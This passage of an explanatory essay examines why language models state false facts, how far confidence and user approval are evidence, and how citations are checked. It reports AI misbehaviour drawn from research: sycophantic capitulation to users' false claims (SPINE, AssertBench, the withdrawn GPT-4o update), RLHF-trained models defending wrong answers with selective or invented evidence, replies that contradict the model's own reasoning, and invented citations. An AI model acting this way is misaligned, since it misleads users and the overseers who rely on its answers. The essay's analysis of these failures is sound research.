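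For example, a model may be asked for a birthday that appears nowhere in its training text, when every answer has to be a date. One date is valid and 364 are errors. The model has no evidence favoring any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It is wrong about the valid date, which makes up half the test, so its error rate is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

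Across many birthdays, we also need to know how often a question will concern someone the model has never read about. Kalai and colleagues use a result from Alan Turing, that the fraction of items appearing exactly once in a random sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. They call this fraction the *singleton rate*. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same distribution will concern people missing from that text. The model can only guess at their birthdays and will nearly always be wrong, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to err on at least 20% of birthday facts.

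The exact bound is slightly lower. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms take off about two percentage points, leaving 18% minus δ. With only 1,000 examples the correction is larger than the singleton rate, and the bound says nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm exists whose error rate is no higher than roughly the singleton rate, so the floor could not be much higher in this setting.

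National capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. An engineer can therefore expect a model's unaided answers to be more accurate for capitals than for dates that appear in only one obituary, even though the model writes both equally fluently.

The singleton result assumes that the facts have no pattern, so that nothing about a person helps to predict her birthday, and that each fact has only one wording. It also assumes that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, though they expect more errors when the distributions differ. They report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between errors, singletons and calibration.

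Of the theorem's assumptions, a finished assistant is most likely to violate calibration. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large, so it would not contradict the theorem. Later training can make a model give that answer more often, and a search tool can supply facts missing from its training text. The bound therefore does not show that assistants must always invent answers. Kalai and colleagues think assistants still do so partly because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, and they propose penalties for wrong answers.

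Singletons don't explain every error either. Models have often invented references, even though authors, publishers and libraries usually mention a book or article many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may be a worse way to store this information than a database of titles.

### Can a model's own confidence stand in for evidence?

Engineers want a score that lets them tell true answers from false ones without looking anything up. They usually compute it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's rating of its own answer, or the agreement between several answers to the same question.

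Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording was. They fall when an answer contains an unusual name, even if the name is right. In the footbridge example, they are highest for 1934.

An engineer can ask the model to rate its confidence with a number or a word such as "high". She can also ask whether a proposed answer is true and read off the probability of the token "True", a method known as P(True). Both ratings come from the same network as the answer, so whatever led the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to rate that answer highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared how models rated answers to multiple-choice exam questions when the answers came from the model and when they came from a user. Every model was more confident and less well calibrated when an answer was presented as its own. P(True) was the least affected of the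 methods tested. The result is evidence against the idea that models inflate their ratings mainly to please users, because they would then have rated the users' answers higher.

Ratings in words can be even worse. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models label their confidence high, medium or low. The labels predicted how well a model's explanation helped others anticipate its behaviour, but not whether its answers were correct.

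*Knowing What You Know* (2026) gives a more encouraging result from software that processes business transactions. The researchers compared how well the model's own confidence score and P(IK) (for "I know"), a separate estimate of whether the model knew the answer, predicted corrections by a human reviewer. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a score correctly ranks a randomly chosen case that needed correction against one that did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's own confidence scored 0.662 and P(IK) scored 0.845. Recalibrating the model's confidence made its percentages more accurate but raised its AUROC only to 0.672, because recalibration hardly changes how the answers rank.

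Reviewers corrected 92.5% of the 20% of transactions with the lowest P(IK), so the score is useful for deciding what to check first. But this result does not show how many errors remained among the transactions the software confirmed automatically. The researchers measured errors by counting reviewers' corrections, and reviewers can miss an error that looks right.

Agreement between repeated answers measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, two independent samples will both contain it 81% of the time. A hundred samples would estimate that 90% more precisely without giving any more reason to believe the answer. All the samples come from the same weights, so whatever caused an error in one, such as a mistake repeated across the training text, is likely to cause it in the others.

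Kalai and colleagues ran a simple version of this check in February 2026, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it kept the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores yield the following approximate percentages:

| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Wrong among answers kept |
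|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 37% |

Agreement is therefore some evidence of truth. Requiring it cut wrong answers by about two-thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some correct answers, and between 13 and 37% of the answers that passed were still wrong, far too many for a system that will use them as premises. The models ran on default settings, and the figures may not hold for later models or for the questions people ordinarily ask.

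Error rates also depend on how often a model declines to answer. On the same questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time. GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time but wrong only 20.8% of the time, because it declined to answer most of the questions.

Comparing different models can catch errors that repeated samples from one model do not. The three chatbots, for instance, gave conflicting answers about PGGB. But models trained on much of the same text can also make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

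In the clinic, the assistant guesses that the patient can safely take penicillin. Most people can, so "yes" is a plausible answer, and the assistant might give it ten times out of ten with high confidence. But if it had only its weights to go on, it would give the same answer for a patient with a dangerous allergy, because its training text almost certainly contains nothing about either patient. The guess is about patients in general, so it adds no support to the claim about this one, however often the assistant repeats it.

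### Do models judge, or only produce what a judgement sounds like?

The SimpleQA questions ask for facts. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) examined a task that calls for assessment, deciding whether a news outlet is reliable. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets and compared the verdicts with those of NewsGuard, whose expert raters follow explicit criteria on accuracy, editorial standards and transparency. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B.

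The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85 to 97% of the outlets it considered unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable outlets, of which GPT-4o mini misclassified 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues attribute this to associations in the training text between right-wing language and misinformation, not to partisan preference.

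The researchers then gave the models only each outlet's web address. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.86 to 0.78 for Gemini and from 0.79 to 0.77 for GPT. The models could therefore reach most of their verdicts without reading anything the outlets had published. A person who knows a newspaper's reputation could do the same, so the verdicts were not necessarily groundless. But a verdict may depend little on the homepage supplied with it, so an engineer should not count the page as support merely because the model had it.

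Loru and colleagues compared 50 ordinary readers with software agents built using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both groups picked five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 Italian outlets both assessed, the agents identified all the unreliable ones but rejected many reliable ones. The people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, as professional fact-checkers do, while the people gave more weight to tone and professional writing.

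Loru and colleagues conclude that models replace deliberation with statistical approximation. They call the result *epistemia*, an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Their comparison of agents with lay readers gives this only weak support, because the lay readers paid more attention to style than the agents did and reached worse verdicts. The researchers suggest that people ranked accuracy first because they had reasoned about the content, whereas the agents were following patterns from training, but the rankings alone cannot show this.

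Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk through a network of tokens, in which nothing internal distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perception to the weighing of values, and argue that models differ from people at every stage. At the stage where a person would notice that she is unsure, they argue, a model has only "forced confidence and hallucination". In their view, larger models only become more fluent, and search tools or memory make a system more convincing without increasing its knowledge.

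Quattrociocchi restates the idea for general readers in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, published in Scientific American. He compares a model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. He describes epistemia as an error in how people interpret models, in which they take fluency as a sign of truth. This claim is separate from the one about how models work, since people could over-trust fluent text even if models evaluated evidence well.

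Critics reply that people and models differ only in how they calibrate their confidence. No finite reasoner can be certain that the future will resemble the past, so both people and machines must decide how much confidence is enough to act on. People calibrate this through the consequences of their actions, and models through statistical patterns. In both cases, they argue, strong evidence leads to action and weak evidence to caution. AI systems can already monitor uncertainty and suspend judgement under explicit rules, which should be impossible if the strong view is right.

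The SimpleQA results support the critics on that last point. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions without being told to be cautious, and in all but one comparison the models declined more often when their instructions required greater certainty. Even if the models were only imitating doubt, as a defender of the strong view can say, a system can use that imitation if it occurs when the model is likely to be wrong. The P(IK) result shows that such a signal can be fairly accurate.

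The critics have a weaker case when a model works from its weights alone. A person who is unsure when a bridge opened can look at the plaque and correct her belief if it is wrong. A model without tools has no such check, however well calibrated it is. Access to documents provides one, at least if the model's answer changes when the documents do, so the claim that such access only makes a system more convincing seems too strong.

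### How confident answers affect readers

A model's calibration helps the reader only if the wording conveys how confident the model is. *The Polite Liar* points out that a model could have confidence scores that exactly match its accuracy and still phrase every answer as a flat statement. The reader then cannot tell whether the score was 55% or 99%.

People also become less willing to admit ignorance when an AI answer is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the model so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong.

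In the second study, participants without AI who had no money at stake declined 17% of the questions and answered 28% correctly. With AI available, they declined 1% and answered 10% correctly, while their average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. The drop in accuracy is unsurprising, because the researchers had arranged for the advice to be bad. The more important finding is that participants became more confident even though their answers were less accurate.

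Paying participants for accuracy helped only a little. In the third study, Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for each correct answer, deducted ten cents for each wrong one and reminded participants of this before every question. With AI available, the share of questions that participants declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%, far below the 41% among those who had the same stakes but no AI. In the fourth study, the advice appeared unrequested, as it does in search summaries, and the effect was just as large. These experiments compare having an AI answer with not having one, so they cannot show how much of the effect is due to confident wording.

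Experiments on explanations come closer to isolating the effect of the text itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation to a model's answer tended to make participants more confident and more likely to adopt the answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong, participants who saw an explanation gave the correct answer only 17.2% of the time, less often than those who saw only the answer. In a small study in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they read its explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. An explanation adds both length and content, so neither experiment shows whether readers were responding to the length or the content.

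Displaying the model's confidence beside its answer may not solve the problem, because a confidence score that is too high can mislead the reader further. Participants in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) became more confident after seeing a model's answers, especially those who also saw how confident the model was.

Not every experiment finds that explanation style matters. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two datasets and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy. The match was closer for predictions from census data than for predictions about students.

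## When is a user's approval evidence that a claim is true?

A fluent answer can make readers more confident even when it is wrong, so their approval may be poor evidence that the answer is true. AI developers nevertheless use approval to train models and decide which versions to release. A deployed assistant may also store a claim because a user said "yes, that's right."

Suppose 70% of an assistant's answers on some topic are true, and users approve 90% of the true answers and 80% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they approve 630 true ones and 240 false ones, so approval raises the probability that an answer is true only from 70% to about 72%. If the users can check the answers, and approve 90% of the true ones but only 10% of the false ones, they approve 630 true answers and 30 false ones, and approval raises the probability to about 95%.

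Both groups approve true answers equally often. They differ in how often they approve false ones, as Bayes' rule makes explicit:

odds of truth after approval = odds before × P(approve | true) / P(approve | false)

The ratio on the right is 1.125 for the users who cannot check and 9 for those who can. If it is 1, approval is no evidence. Disapproval has its own ratio, and when users approve nearly everything, a rejection is more informative than an approval. The users who cannot check reject 10% of true answers and 20% of false ones, so a rejection lowers the probability that an answer is true from 70% to about 54%.

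### From pairs of answers to a reward model

Developers usually begin by training a pretrained model on examples of good answers. Many then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score. In the most widely used version, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers predict the choice between them:

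P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters pick answer A over answer B three times in four, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. Only the difference matters, since adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction. A high score therefore means that raters would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives. It is not the probability that the answer is true, and one false answer can score well above another because it is better written.

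The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of a common form of this training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a user believes that the footbridge, which opened in 1932, opened in 1934. Before training, the model agrees with her 20% of the time and corrects her 80% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer three times in four, then at β = 1 that answer's weight triples from 0.2 to 0.6, while the correction's weight stays at 0.8, so the model agrees 43% of the time. At β = 2 the agreeing answer's weight grows ninefold and the model agrees 69% of the time, although it has learned nothing about the bridge. A model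 that almost never agreed before training would change much less, because the same increase would apply to a much smaller starting weight.

### How training can reward agreement and confidence

Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Shapira and colleagues study the case where the model endorses a false belief the user has expressed. They prove that training that pushes only weakly towards high scores increases such agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections.

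Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without training the AI system to agree more. Suppose 60% of raters pick the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair the agreement is so plainly wrong that 99% pick the correction. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons. But the reward model scores answers in log-odds, which are +0.41 for agreement in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative. Weak training on these scores would make the system correct users a little more often.

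To test how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections per prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and reduced it where they favoured correction. Selecting the highest-scoring answer can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on what raters rewarded.

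An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found a similar bias in the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2. Answers selected using the reward model's score were more sycophantic than those selected using a version designed to avoid sycophancy. People also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

Preference training can also affect how confident a model sounds. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested models on a set of common-sense questions and found that their stated confidence varied widely before this training and was mostly high afterwards.

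In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes answers more accurate or only more convincing. They trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, using a reward model based on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. After training, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The researchers reported that the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

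These error rates limit how strongly approval can support a claim. Even if the evaluators had approved every correct answer, their approval could have raised a prior of 70% to at most 83% before training and 77% after it. People with more time would probably have caught more errors, so the result applies to approvers who cannot check thoroughly, including many chatbot users.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

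In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update made several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

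Shapira and colleagues suspect that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. This would explain why thumbs-up feedback is risky, since users who give it are rating answers to their own prompts.

OpenAI also used approval to decide whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial measured whether people were pleased, so it was unlikely to reveal a model that pleased them too much. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that the documentation for GPT-5 later described a reward signal aimed at reducing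 sycophancy.

Some recent papers question how much of the problem comes from preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that training on preferences plays only a secondary role, and that many papers repeat the standard explanation without testing it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human choices. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. When the user is right, a rater who prefers the answer that agrees is also choosing the true one. The GPT-4o case cannot settle the question, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

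A penalty on all agreement would therefore punish many correct answers. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward only when the user's belief is false, and making it just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. To apply it, developers would need to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. The researchers have not yet tested the full method.

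### When a user disputes a fact

Lee and Chowdhary (2025), in *AssertBench*, tested whether a user's assertion alone could change a model's judgment of a fact. They presented each of 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset in three ways. The user claimed to know that the statement was correct, claimed to know that it was incorrect, or said they did not know. The user gave no reason in any version.

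Most of the seven models, all now old, moved towards the user's view. Compared with the neutral version, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by more than 35% when the user called the statement correct and fell by nearly 30% when the user called it incorrect. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception, and its accuracy rose in both cases. The models' stated confidence matched their accuracy worst when the user was wrong, so an engineer could not rely on it to catch these errors.

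In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested newer models under longer pressure. A language model played a user who was certain of something false and never gave in. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight, when they actually sense metal. Each conversation ended when the tested model *collapsed*, meaning that it asserted the false claim as a general truth, or after it had replied 25 times. The researchers used 100 questions containing a false factual assumption and 100 containing a stereotype.

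| Model | Did not state the correct fact at first | Collapsed within 5 turns (facts) | Collapsed within 25 turns (facts) | Collapsed within 25 turns (stereotypes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The collapse rates for facts include conversations in which the model did not state the correct fact at first. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models resisted stereotypes better because developers specifically train them not to endorse stereotypes, but do not give them comparable training to hold to facts.

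Few real users would argue for 25 turns, and the simulated user was skilled at applying pressure. When a fixed script replaced it, DeepSeek's collapse rate within five turns fell from 50% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. A human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the collapse rates are too high to be mostly judging errors.

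The correct fact still appeared in the written reasoning for 83% of the factual collapses by DeepSeek and Gemini, and for half of those by Claude Sonnet 5 for which reasoning was available. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply omitted the note. Written reasoning is limited evidence, but these cases suggest that supplying the correct fact would not be enough to prevent many of the collapses.

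### New evidence and mere insistence

A system should still be able to change its answer when a user objects. *The Polite Liar* describes a model that gave the exact time in Tokyo, then withdrew its answer when the user asked whether it was sure and pointed out that it had no access to real-time data. The model was right to withdraw the answer because the objection removed the only ground for the claim. An engineer could confirm the objection by checking whether the model had access to a clock.

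A user who only repeats a claim adds little evidence that it is true. Her first statement that a footbridge opened in 1934 may be some evidence, since she might have read the date on the plaque. But if she sincerely believes it, she will probably repeat it when challenged, whether or not it is true. The likelihood ratio for the repetition is therefore close to 1, and ten repetitions add little more evidence than one. If she sends a photograph of the plaque, she does add evidence, because she probably could not have produced the photograph if the date were wrong.

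In SPINE, the models retreated from correct positions most often after emotional appeals. A judge scored how firmly each reply held to the correct position, and that score fell after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 21.6% of plain objections and 20.0% of messages that used faulty logic. The simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already weakening. Even so, a user's distress is not evidence about how traffic lights work, and a system should not change its answer about them because of it.

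When a user disputes a stored claim, the system can separate her opinion from any document, observation or argument she offers. It passes that material to a checker that does not see how often or how strongly she objected. If she offers no such material, the claim keeps its status and the system records that she disagrees.

### Separating "I believe p" from "p"

To record a disagreement properly, a system has to represent a belief it does not share. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark on which models often failed to acknowledge a user's false belief. KaBLE uses 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history and medicine, half true and half altered to be false, in 13 tasks. In one task, the user states "I believe that p" and asks whether she believes p. The right answer is yes, whether or not p is true.

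Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports figures from the later published study of 24 models. GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones, and DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models in the study (GPT-4o and those released after it in 2024 and 2025) recognised a false belief 95% of the time when it belonged to someone else, such as "Mary", but only 62.6% of the time when it belonged to the user. Yet these models could usually tell true statements from false ones, with an average accuracy of about 91% according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). Current models may do better.

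The models in KaBLE corrected users too readily, whereas sycophantic models agree too readily, but both confuse whether a user believes a claim with whether the claim is true. A sycophantic model concludes that p is true because the user believes it. The models in KaBLE denied that the user believed p because p was false.

### Are these systems indifferent to truth?

*The Polite Liar* argues that preference training produces systems that are structurally indifferent to truth. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, and a bullshitter, who cares only about the impression he makes. According to the paper, raters reward fluency, helpfulness and a pleasant tone, and mark down answers that admit uncertainty. Training on their choices therefore favours polite, confident assertion whether or not there is evidence for it.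 The paper cites a 2023 study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' answers for quality and empathy, although nobody had separately assessed their accuracy.

The argument describes well what can happen when raters cannot check claims, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but it goes too far as an account of all preference training. OpenAI lists correctness among the factors in its reward signals, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored corrections higher on most prompts. Truth therefore affects the reward, though often too weakly. The SPINE results also do not fit indifference to truth very well, because a model whose reasoning contains the correct fact while its reply asserts the opposite is behaving more like Frankfurt's liar than his bullshitter.

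*The Polite Liar* proposes training raters to penalise unjustified assertions and reward appropriate uncertainty. To tell which assertions are unjustified, raters would need the relevant documents and enough time to read them.

### When a user's word deserves weight

Deferring to users is often reasonable, because they are often right. In AssertBench, o3-mini's accuracy rose more when users were right than it fell when they were wrong. Following users as it did would have made it more accurate overall on those statements if about 46% or more of their verdicts had been right. All the statements were true, so the experiment does not show what would happen when a user vouches for a false one. A model that simply copies its users will be wrong whenever they are and cannot help them find their mistakes.

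On some subjects the user is usually the best source available. A traveller is very unlikely to say she prefers an aisle seat if she doesn't. The same is true when she says she plans to fly on 14 March, though she may later change her mind. But her plan does not show that the airline has a flight that day, so the assistant needs to check the timetable. People also have special authority about their own experience, though less about its causes. A man can report that his knee hurts, but he may be wrong that he has torn a ligament. On general facts, such as when a bridge was built, a user's word deserves only as much weight as her expertise or access to the evidence justifies.

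A patient who says penicillin has never been a problem is partly reporting experience and partly drawing a conclusion from it. The assistant can record at once that the patient said this. How strongly the remark supports the claim that the patient can safely take penicillin depends on how likely a patient with an allergy would be to say the same thing. Someone who had a severe reaction last year is very unlikely to say it. But a patient might say it after forgetting a childhood reaction, or after reacting to amoxicillin without knowing that it is a type of penicillin. Someone who has never taken penicillin could also say it truthfully.

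The assistant can get better evidence by asking which antibiotics the patient has taken, when, and what happened. "I finished a course of amoxicillin last spring and had no rash" would be new evidence, and the clinic could check the prescription. If the patient only repeats more firmly that penicillin has never been a problem, the assistant should not change its assessment. The clinician should be careful about counting the assistant's "yes" as separate support, since the assistant may be echoing the patient. If the clinician then clicks thumbs-up because the answer looks right, her approval adds almost no evidence unless she has checked the record.

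## What counts as support, and how well can it be checked?

A clinician who checks the record still has to work out what each entry supports. The note from 2009 is evidence that the patient developed a rash after taking amoxicillin, but it doesn't establish that the drug caused the rash. A hurried reader may conclude that penicillin was the cause, and someone may later copy that conclusion into the record as a "penicillin allergy".

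A full check of support has five steps:

1. Split the claim into parts, including relations such as cause and time.
2. Find a source for each part.
3. Test whether the source implies the part.
4. Trace where the source got its information.
5. Judge how reliable that origin is.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a design for AI-written papers that records several of these steps separately. Each draft sentence has one result for its citation, another for whether the evidence implies it, and others for its origin and scope, so an editor can see which step failed.

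### Splitting the claim

"Penicillin caused the 2009 rash" combines three claims: the patient had a rash in 2009, the patient had taken a penicillin-family drug before it appeared, and the drug caused the rash. The note supports the first two. It gives only weak support to the third, because patients usually take amoxicillin for an infection, and some infections also cause rashes. A similar reaction to a second course of the drug would be better evidence that the drug caused the rash.

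Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar case in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*. A news article reported that a man with laboratory-confirmed measles had died, but that doctors had not yet established the cause. An automatic summary described him as "a man who died of measles". An earlier method of splitting text would extract "the man died of measles" as a single fact and reject all of it. Cattan and colleagues instead turn each relation into a question with an answer. The article supports "Who died? A man" but not "How did someone die? From measles".

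People judged more than 3,000 of these small claims against source texts. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns, the source supported some of the relations but not others. A checker that gives one verdict per sentence would not show which part needs correcting.

Automatic splitting can also lose part of the claim. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had language models split the claim that an agent had completed its task. Three other language model runs then judged whether the parts together implied the original claim. On programming tasks, they judged that the parts did in 92 to 99% of checks when GPT-5.6 Sol had split the claim, but in only 67 to 82% when the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B had. If a splitter drops the word "caused" from the penicillin claim, every remaining part can pass although nobody has checked the causal link.

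### Finding a source and testing what it implies

A source *entails* a part if the part must be true whenever the source is correct. Automatic checkers usually apply a looser standard, under which a source entails a part if a typical reader would infer the part from it. Many checkers classify a part as entailed by the source, contradicted by it or neither. Cattan and colleagues combine the last two as "not supported". That is enough to find unsupported text, but a system also needs to identify contradictions, because they may be a reason to withdraw a claim.

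Researchers call a related property *attribution*. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Rashkin and colleagues defined in 2023 when a statement is attributable to an identified source, and showed that people can judge this reliably. Roughly, a statement is attributable if a reader would find it correct with "according to this source" in front of it. The test therefore establishes only that the source asserts the statement.

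Finding the right source can be harder than checking what it implies. *Beyond fabrication* examines papers written by AI research agents. The agents' experiments leave thousands of machine-written results, many of which contain the same number but measure different quantities. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.84, a search for "0.84" may find a result from another experiment.

Negative claims pose a different problem, because there may be no passage to cite. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a system for answering legal questions, lists them as a case its checker does not yet handle explicitly. The clinic would face the same problem with "the record contains no severe reaction to penicillin". The best support for that claim is a log showing which records the assistant searched and how.

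### Supported but false, true but unsupported

Suppose an airline's timetable misprints a 7.50 flight as 7.40. The claim that the flight leaves at 7.40 has support but is false, so an engineer needs to correct the timetable and look for other claims that depend on it. If a model guesses 7.50 from its weights, its claim is true but has no support, and the engineer needs to find a source.

In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, an auditing program judges separately whether the agent's log supports each claim and whether the claim is verified, refuted or unverified.

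People also publish true claims without adequate support. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 papers, model descriptions and vendor documents claiming that a compressed model performs as well as the original. It checked whether each evaluation was large enough to detect the difference that its publisher called negligible. A test of 100 questions, for example, would usually miss a drop of one percentage point. Several of the claims are very probably correct, according to the paper, but a reader could not learn this from an evaluation that was too small.

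### How often do AI citations support the text?

*Beyond fabrication* describes a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines, which found that citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. Many early complaints were about citations to works that did not exist. *BizSage* (2026) cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which language models working alone invented between 14% and 95% of their citations.

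Systems that search for documents can do much better on this measure. *BizSage* is a research assistant for business topics. Its developers checked all 894 citations in 20 of its outputs and found that none were invented. A rival system, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five, but about 40% of its real citations came from unrelated fields, so a citation that exists can still be useless as support.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested whether the sources that models cite support the specific claims they are cited for. Three models answered unsolved biomedical questions and produced 4,649 citations to real sources. Of these, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% referred to the wrong paper. A second judging model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. The paper found no detectable link between wrong citations and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, so a reader cannot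 assume that a careful-looking answer has correct citations.

Figures from other audits seem more favourable. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites a study that found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. *SurveyGraph* (2026), which presents a system for writing literature reviews, reports at least partial support for 80.6% of 160 cited sentences. That result is based on matching words, however, and a sentence that reverses a cited paper's conclusion can share most of its words with the paper.

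Much of the variation may come from how researchers count partial support. In *OpenBioRQ*, 84% of citations pass if partial support counts, but only 37% pass if full support is required. A system that uses a claim as a premise needs the stricter count, since the unsupported part may be the part it relies on.

Most large audits use language models as judges, so their results also depend on how accurate those judges are. For *GANDR*, two people labelled 148 claims from legal answers without seeing the automatic checker's verdicts. The checker flagged 87.5% of the claims that people found faulty, and 80.2% of its flags were correct. But when choosing among "supported", "partly supported", "unsupported" and "cited to the wrong source", it matched the people's labels only 45.8% of the time.

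Such a checker is useful for choosing which claims a person should read. Used as the only check before claims enter a knowledge store, it would have let through one in eight of the faulty claims in this sample. The rate may differ elsewhere because the researchers selected the sample to cover different verdicts rather than at random.

### Two sources, or one source twice?

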